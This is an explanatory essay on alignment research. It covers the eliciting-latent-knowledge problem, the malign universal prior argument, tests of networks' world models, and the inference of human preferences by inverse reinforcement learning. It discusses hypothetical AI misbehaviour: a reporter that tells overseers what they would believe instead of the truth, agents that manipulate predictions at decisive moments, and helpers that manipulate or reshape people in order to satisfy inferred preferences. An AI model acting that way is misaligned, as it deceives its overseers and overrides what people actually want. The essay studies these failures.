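Even if a network has learned the truth about its world, people still need a way to extract it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks normal, although the predictor may internally represent the theft.

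The natural remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the training answers in cases they feel sure about. Two very different reporters can learn to give those answers:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
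- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

A model that predicts what is true and a model that predicts what people believe agree whenever people are right, and disagree when camera footage misleads everyone. Testing them on held-out human answers doesn't distinguish them, since those answers also record what people believe.

A penalty on length could favour either reporter. If the predictor represents the diamond's position in one obvious place, the translator can be very short, while the simulator has to include a description of how people interpret video. But the predictor might represent the world in terms that have no simple relation to "diamond" or "vault", and the translator could then be very long. The predictor might also already contain a detailed model of people, because it has to predict what they do. The simulator could reuse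 that model and would need only a short instruction to locate it.

Mistakes in the training answers further favour the simulator. Suppose people are wrong about 1,000 of 100,000 cases. The simulator reproduces their mistakes, while a two-part code based on the translator has to correct 1,000 answers, which takes about 8,100 bits. The simulator then has the shorter total description unless the translator itself is more than 8,100 bits shorter. The 2021 report also considers penalising slow reporters, since working out what a person would infer takes time. Translating from a very large predictor might take even longer, so this penalty could also favour the simulator.

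Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the problem by marking the difference in the training data. A newspaper's claim that the diamond is safe would enter as "the newspaper said so", and the system would treat "the diamond is safe" as a separate hypothesis about the world. This removes the most obvious reason for a system to repeat what people say. But the system must still learn which state of the world the words refer to, and they say it has to infer this from the wider pattern of evidence. They specify what the method for labelling statements must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

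### Could other minds control the universal prior?

A human simulator gives wrong answers without intending anything. In a 2016 essay, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, Christiano argued that Solomonoff's universal prior could put most of its weight on hypotheses whose predictions come from agents with aims of their own. People now often say that the prior may be "malign". The argument has five steps:

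1. The universal prior includes programs that simulate whole universes from simple laws and output whatever happens at some specified place in them.
2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes, and some of them may want to influence what happens elsewhere.
3. These beings could realise that people in other universes might base decisions on the universal prior. Whatever the beings write at an easily specified place in their own universe then acts as a hypothesis in that prior.
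4. They reproduce the data that those people see, and their hypothesis keeps its weight because its predictions are correct.
5. When an important decision comes, they change the predictions to get the outcome they want.

This matters only if such hypotheses have more weight than the true one. Christiano's reason for thinking they might is that a program has to do more than state the laws of nature. To predict the readings of one particular camera in our universe, it must also specify which camera, out of everything in the universe. The beings can skip most places and concentrate on data that important decisions depend on. The following figures are invented:

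| Part of the description | True program (bits) | Beings' program (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the simulated universe | 500 | 500 |
| Where to read the output | 300 | 100 |
| Choice of these data among 2^100 important sources | none | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 700 |

The beings' program starts with odds of 2^100 to 1 over the true one, and the odds don't change as long as both predict correctly. But if specifying where to read the beings' output takes 250 bits instead of 100, their program totals 850 bits, 50 more than the true one, and the odds favor the true program instead. Nobody knows the real figures, and a change of programming language could easily reverse the result.

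The regret bound, which is 800 bits here, is a partial defence of the universal prior because it limits how many bad forecasts the beings can cause. A forecast that gives a probability of one in a thousand to what then happens loses about 10 bits, so the beings could cause at most about 80 such errors in total. That limit is useful in weather forecasting, but it doesn't help someone whose first serious error is fatal, because it doesn't limit the harm each error does.

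Critics also doubt that the beings could carry out the plan. They would have to guess which programming language we use to measure program length and work out which data we see, and different groups might compete to send different predictions. A benign program might also save bits by concentrating on important data, without simulating any beings. Christiano's argument then works only if letting beings evolve and decide what is important takes fewer bits than defining importance directly. This is possible but hard to check.

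Nobody can run the universal prior, and an approximation with a strict time limit would never finish simulating a universe. Penalising slow programs would weaken the argument, but it would also penalise the true laws if those take long to compute. I think the argument gives little reason to fear the methods in use today, but it does undermine the assumption that an ideal simplicity prior would be safe if we could compute it. It also matters for the assumption by Bengio and colleagues that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. They make a plausible case for this in networks with random starting weights, but someone who used a prior over all programs would need a separate argument.

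### Interventions, changed conditions and inspection

Several tests can reveal errors that ordinary validation misses. The most direct is to change the conditions, as the taxi detours did. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this systematically with 24 networks trained on chess games. An opponent that always moved legally tried to trick each network into an illegal reply. For one network, trained on 10 million random games, the results were:

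| How the opponent chose its legal moves | Games in which the network made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The moves the network itself thought likeliest | 17% |
| At random | 67% |
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97% |

All 24 networks sometimes broke the rules. Testing a network on the games it naturally produces can therefore greatly underestimate how often it breaks the rules in other games.

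Looking inside a network can help explain such failures, but finding information there doesn't show that the network uses it. Balogh and Jelasity trained simple programs to read the positions of the pieces from the networks' internal activity. In most of the networks, the positions these programs read out had no causal role in choosing the next move.

Interventions test whether information has such a role. Beckmann and colleagues let a taxi reach one intersection, then replaced the network's internal signal for that place with the signal for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would have reached the destination from the substituted place. It chose that turn in only 8% of trials when the replacement signal came from a random intersection, and never when the signal was left unchanged. This is much stronger evidence of a working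 map than a high score on predicting the next turn.

All these tests rely on someone who already knows the streets or the rules. To test whether a system can discover unknown laws, researchers can invent a world and keep its laws secret. In one world from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a language model correctly found that gravity weakened in proportion to distance, and gave an elegant derivation from the geometry of two dimensions. But it missed the law's steady northward drift and wrongly assumed that every particle attracted the others. The derivation made the incomplete law look better supported than it was, and the model scored 0.4 out of 1.

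In the vault example, people could open the door in some cases and check. They would train the reporter on answers based on the video, then test it on cases in which the camera had fooled them. The original human simulator would fail this test. But a reporter that simulated someone who had watched the video and opened the door would pass, and it would still mislead people about anything they could not discover by opening the door.

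## Inferring human preferences

People could open the vault to check what the reporter told them about the diamond. They can't check what somebody wants this way, so a human or machine helper has to infer it mostly from what the person does. Explanations that predict exactly the same choices can disagree completely about what the person wants, so a short explanation that fits someone's past choices and predicts new ones need not be close to the truth.

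Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. It represents a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. They add that every method has to assume some link between reward and behaviour, although nobody has an accurate account of that link in people. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can accept the wrong reward function if the copying works, but someone who wants to know what the driver cares about cannot.

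Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each action's value. If tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee 1, that person chooses tea e²/(e² + e) ≈ 73% of the time. IRL does the reverse, using the 73% to estimate that tea is worth 1 more than coffee.

Inferring preferences from behavior goes wrong when people make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that attributed the missed deadline to impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write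 it again.

### Planner-reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a helper could infer without assuming any particular bias. They describe a person by a planner-reward pair. The reward R is what the person wants, and the planner p is the person's way of acting on it, including every bias and mistake. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation:

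p(R) = π.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the helper already knows the human's policy π completely, so more data about the human's behavior would not help. The helper only has to split π into a planner and a reward.

Human preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. Any reward function fits a person's observed policy π perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs π, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

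The helper also cannot rule out a large shortfall by acting cautiously. Suppose it must serve one of two desserts, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to the diner. If it always serves the first, its shortfall could be 2, because the first might be worth −1 and the second 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected shortfall to 1, and no strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that in general, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its shortfall at least half as large as the largest possible one.

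As with the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, a simplicity prior looks like the natural remedy. The paper's main claim is that it fails here.

### A diner who takes the second-best dessert

Suppose a restaurant has 20 desserts and offers a few of them each night. One diner's choices all fit a single ranking of the 20: she always takes the dessert that ranks second among those on offer. Her friends say that she likes the top one best and politely leaves it for somebody else. Stating the ranking takes log₂ 20! = 61 bits. The other lengths in the table are invented, and the last column assumes that her friends are right:

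| What she wants | How she acts on it | Planner (bits) | Reward (bits) | Total (bits) | What a helper would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desserts in the order of the ranking | Takes the second-best | 10 | 61 | 71 | Her favourite |
| Desserts in the reverse order | Takes the second-worst | 10 | 61 | 71 | The one she likes least |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | 71 | 2 | 73 | Anything |
| Exactly the dessert she takes | Always gets what she wants | 5 | 71 | 76 | Her second-favourite |
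| Anything but the dessert she takes | Always gets what she wants least | 5 | 72 | 77 | Anything but her second-favourite |

All five explanations predict the same choice from every menu. If they are the only candidates, a simplicity prior gives her friends' explanation and the reversed ranking a probability of 44% each. The last three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, in which either the planner or the reward contains the whole policy.

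Their general argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a program for a planner-reward pair can get π by running the planner on the reward, which takes one short extra command. So π is never much longer than the shortest pair that produces it.
2. Each degenerate pair is only slightly longer than π. For example, one can define a reward of 1 for whatever action π prescribes and 0 for any other, and add a planner that takes the action with the highest reward.
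3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within some constant c bits of the shortest pair, whatever the shortest pair is.

Getting the opposite reward takes only one step, which is to put a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner so that the two cancel.

How much this proves depends on c. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if its c is intuitively small, and they admit that the result is false in some strange languages. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) complained that the submitted version set no upper limit on its constant, so the result would be weak if the constant were large. The complaint is fair, because a difference of only 20 bits means odds of a million to one. It matters less for the opposite reward, since two minus signs are short in any familiar language. If they add 5 bits, a simplicity prior still gives the opposite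 reward about a 3% chance against the intended one, and a helper that pursued it would do the worst thing possible by the intended reward.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. A penalty on slow explanations doesn't count against the habit explanation, which runs as fast as the policy itself. If the planner and the reward must instead be about equally complex, a pair can meet that requirement by describing the diner as acting out of habit in some situations and as wanting exactly what she takes in the others.

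### Does the intended explanation take more bits?

In the table, her friends' explanation ties for the shortest. But Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for real people the intended pair, the one that agrees with human judgments about what is a mistake, is much longer than the degenerate ones. They argue for this informally, with examples such as an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Any account of behaviour must include this effect, but the intended pair must also record that it is a mistake and that paying more for better chocolate is not.

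Suppose the diner has 30 such quirks, some tastes and some mistakes. Every explanation has to describe the quirks. Labeling them all tastes, or all mistakes, adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. Labeling each one separately can add 30 bits, which puts the odds against the correct labeling at a billion to one.

People also disagree about how to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which hearing an argument changed people's minds about which choice between gambles was rational.

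These arguments don't prove the conjecture. If a short rule sorts the quirks correctly, the extra 30 bits disappear. The brain might also produce behaviour by running something very like the intended planner on the intended reward. The shortest program for the behaviour could then contain that pair, and the habit explanation, which has to include a program for the behaviour, would be slightly longer than the intended one. The complexity of the intended pair doesn't rule this out, because human behaviour is complicated too. But the brain may not divide neatly into a reward and a planner, and even if it does, the explanation with the opposite reward still differs in length by only a few bits.

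Physicists face a similar choice when they divide the world's history into laws and starting conditions, since they could put the whole history into the starting conditions. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why the ambiguity is worse for preferences. When two physical theories always make the same predictions, as Chen's two accounts of electrodynamics do, engineers can use either, so it hardly matters in practice which is true. Two explanations of a person's behavior can also make the same predictions, yet a helper might do opposite things depending on which one it accepts. A commenter on the essay points out that a helper might decide that somebody drinks coffee only by mistake. By similar reasoning, it might decide that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake.

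### The diner's choices under cross-validation

Suppose a researcher records the diner's choices on 100 evenings and runs ten-fold cross-validation. All five explanations yield the same predictions from whatever ranking the researcher estimates in each round. They therefore get the same score on every split, and the test doesn't change the odds between them.

Cross-validation helps the researcher find π. For example, it would expose an explanation that only listed a person's past choices, because the list couldn't predict choices from a new menu. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume the helper already has π, and the ambiguity remains.

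Asking the diner doesn't solve the problem, because speech is behaviour too. If she says "I would have loved the cheesecake", the full policy includes that sentence, and the habit explanation predicts it as well as her friends' explanation does. The sentence is evidence about what she wants only if we assume that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. They point out that people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, and conclude that people must share such assumptions and can't have learned them from observation alone.

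Their result therefore leaves open two approaches that might help. A researcher can add assumptions and use data to determine the rest, or study how a person reaches a decision as well as the decision itself.

### Two ways to play the same hand

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the second kind of help with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and believe from his confidence that he will. Both rewards explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

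Someone who could read her reasoning could tell the two cases apart. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half.

However, the reader would have to know which part of the procedure stands for "my chance of winning". A computer program might have a label for that part, though the label could be wrong, and a brain has no labels. Neuroscientists might identify the signal by changing it and watching what Alice does, much as researchers did with the taxi network's signal for its location. To call something a signal for what she *wants*, they would still need an assumption about how wants normally affect behaviour. That assumption would be easier to defend than a bare preference for short explanations, because evidence from many people and many kinds of decision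 could support it.

### Learning a person's biases from known tasks

When researchers already know what a person is trying to do in some tasks, they can learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer the reward in others. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated demonstrators in small mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned the planner from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more.

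Each inferred reward was scored by how much of the true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it. The average over all 12 demonstrators was 89.5%, compared with 67.0% for networks trained to assume an optimal demonstrator and 79.7% for networks trained to assume a noisily rational one. Another method, which used no known rewards, reached 86.4%. It trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

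When the researchers left out that optimal starting point, the average fell to 2.6%. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves in new mazes that had the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly in new mazes | True reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning, near-optimal choices assumed | 25.7% | 98.1% |
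| Learned planner, optimal starting point | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned planner, no starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |

A researcher who chose by predictive accuracy would have picked the method that learned almost nothing about the reward. Testing would therefore have been misleading, not just uninformative as in the diner's case. The first row's low accuracy is partly because several moves are often equally good. The 2.6% was also identical for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on their behaviour, or perhaps that something went wrong in the experiment. Even so, the comparison shows that a test on new situations can favour a flexible planner for absorbing what belongs in the reward.

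Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the demonstrators' biases helped somewhat, but that using a network instead of an exact planner lost more than this gained. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. With two of the noisy demonstrators, exact planning collected 9% of the reward, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was 72%, well below the learned planners. All the demonstrators were simulated and kept the same bias from maze to maze, which people may not do.

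### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

Any model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward. They showed that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, even a very small error in the model can badly distort the reward. For any level of closeness, one can construct a person who fits the model that closely but for whom the squared error in the reward is more than half the largest possible. Such a person is unlikely to exist in practice, because the construction changes behaviour only at the exact actions in the data.

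They also prove a more reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence is the extra log loss, in nats, from predicting the person with the assumed model instead of the true one. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action falls as the reward moves away from the one that best explains that action. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02. The theorem requires, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Some simple navigation problems violate this condition. In experiments with simulated biases and with data from real people, small errors in the model produced only small errors in the inferred reward.

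The two papers are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would determine the reward given the right model of the person, and they measure the model's error at the true reward. Nobody can compute that error from behaviour alone. A model in which the diner takes the second-worst dessert predicts her choices perfectly when combined with the reversed ranking. Its error is large only if her ranking is not really reversed, and her ranking is what we are trying to infer.

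Some errors do more harm than others. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, consider a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper never got to judge the cheaper package on its merits, the robot may conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot believes they had, so the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite reward.

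A person's bias can also help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer knows about it. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one the person prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who assumed rationality would miss or misread this evidence.

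Skalse and Abate study three standard models of behaviour: perfect optimality, noisy rationality, and a variant that keeps behaviour as random as the goal allows. They work out exactly which errors each model tolerates, and they expect some error to remain in all but very narrow settings. A researcher can use such results to determine how accurate a model has to be, but still needs a way to find out how accurate it is.

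### Scoring a goal by how well someone achieves it

The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a different use of description length. It asks how hard it would be to do as well as the person did by the standard of a given goal. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define the score as

g = −log₂ (probability that a policy drawn from a baseline does at least as well).

To compare goals, one subtracts the number of bits needed to state each goal.

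Suppose a chess player wins so often that only one policy in a billion drawn from the baseline would do as well. The goal of winning then scores about 30 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to state the goal. Almost any policy loses at least as often as this player, so the goal of losing scores about 0. Having no goal also scores 0, because every policy satisfies it equally well. The goal of making exactly these moves scores high at first, but stating it takes about as many bits as stating the moves, so little remains after the subtraction. The proposal therefore gives low scores to all the degenerate explanations that a simplicity prior allowed.

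In practice the baseline would have to count computing time. Otherwise, a short program that searched every possible game would play perfectly, and winning would look easy.

The diner is a harder case. Suppose that she always takes the second-best of four desserts on 100 evenings, and that the baseline chooses at random. If her goal is the second-best dessert, random choices would do as well as hers once in 4^100 attempts, which gives a score of 200 bits. If her goal is the best dessert, and the four are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, random choices would do as well about once in 250,000 attempts, which gives a score of 18 bits. A different baseline could narrow the gap but not reverse it, because any policy that always takes the second-best matches her result under either goal. The extra bits needed to specify "second-best" would not offset the 182-bit difference.

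So the score favours the view that she wants what she reliably gets. This relies on another normative assumption, that people are good at achieving their goals, which fails where a bias is strong and consistent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a related measure of how far behaviour is directed at a goal, which works with a known goal or a set of candidates. A further problem with applying Kosoy and Appel's framework to people is that it implies the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones. Kosoy says the right response is unclear.

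### Tests that depend on an assumption

A test can help separate these explanations only once somebody has made an assumption. The simplest test is to ask people whether they endorse what a helper has inferred. Suppose the diner correctly says whether a quirk is a taste or a mistake 80% of the time. Each answer then changes the odds that the quirk is a taste by a factor of 4, and three independent answers that agree change them by a factor of 64. The 80% is part of the assumption, because nobody can check it against her real tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's statements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. A researcher could vary the order, present arguments on both sides and ask again a month later, then give less weight to answers that changed.

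Language models could make such questioning easier, and they have probably learned many of the assumptions people use to interpret one another. Asked why the diner left the cheesecake, a model might well mention politeness. But a model trained to predict human writing gives, at best, the explanation people would give. Like the human simulator in the vault example, it would repeat a mistake that everyone made. Comparing its answers with people's judgments therefore tests whether it has learned their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are right about the diner.

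Choices under changed conditions provide a different kind of evidence. If the diner takes the top dessert when she eats alone, her friends' account looks better. Someone could still say that she wants the second-best in company and the best when alone. Her friends might even agree, since a person can want to be polite. To choose between these descriptions, the researcher has to assume which wants stay fixed when circumstances change.

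Shah and colleagues mention a case in which people's choices conflict over time. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically choose the $110. Thirty days later, some of them take $100 immediately instead of waiting a day for $110. Correctly predicting both choices would not determine which one a helper should respect.

Researchers can also ask whether a goal or belief inferred in one setting predicts behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask this about AI systems, which developers can't safely test in every situation. Success would show that an explanation is useful for prediction, though the diner's five explanations would all pass this test.

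A helper that infers people's preferences from their choices should not itself change the conditions under which they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they like it. More generally, a helper that is unsure what people want may estimate that it will do best by changing them into people who are easy to satisfy. Choices people make after such influence are poor evidence for the preferences the helper infers.

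Comparing several methods can show where the assumptions matter. For the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, Shah and colleagues recovered 8.5% of the reward by assuming perfect choices and 90.7% by assuming noisy ones. A researcher without access to the true reward could not have calculated these percentages, but could have seen that the two methods recommended different actions. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption. Most of the methods described here assume that people roughly pursue what they want, so they would probably all make the same mistake about a consistently polite diner. Where methods based on different assumptions disagree, the helper can ask the person, or choose an action that is acceptable under each inferred reward. For example, it could put all the desserts on the table and let the diner choose.
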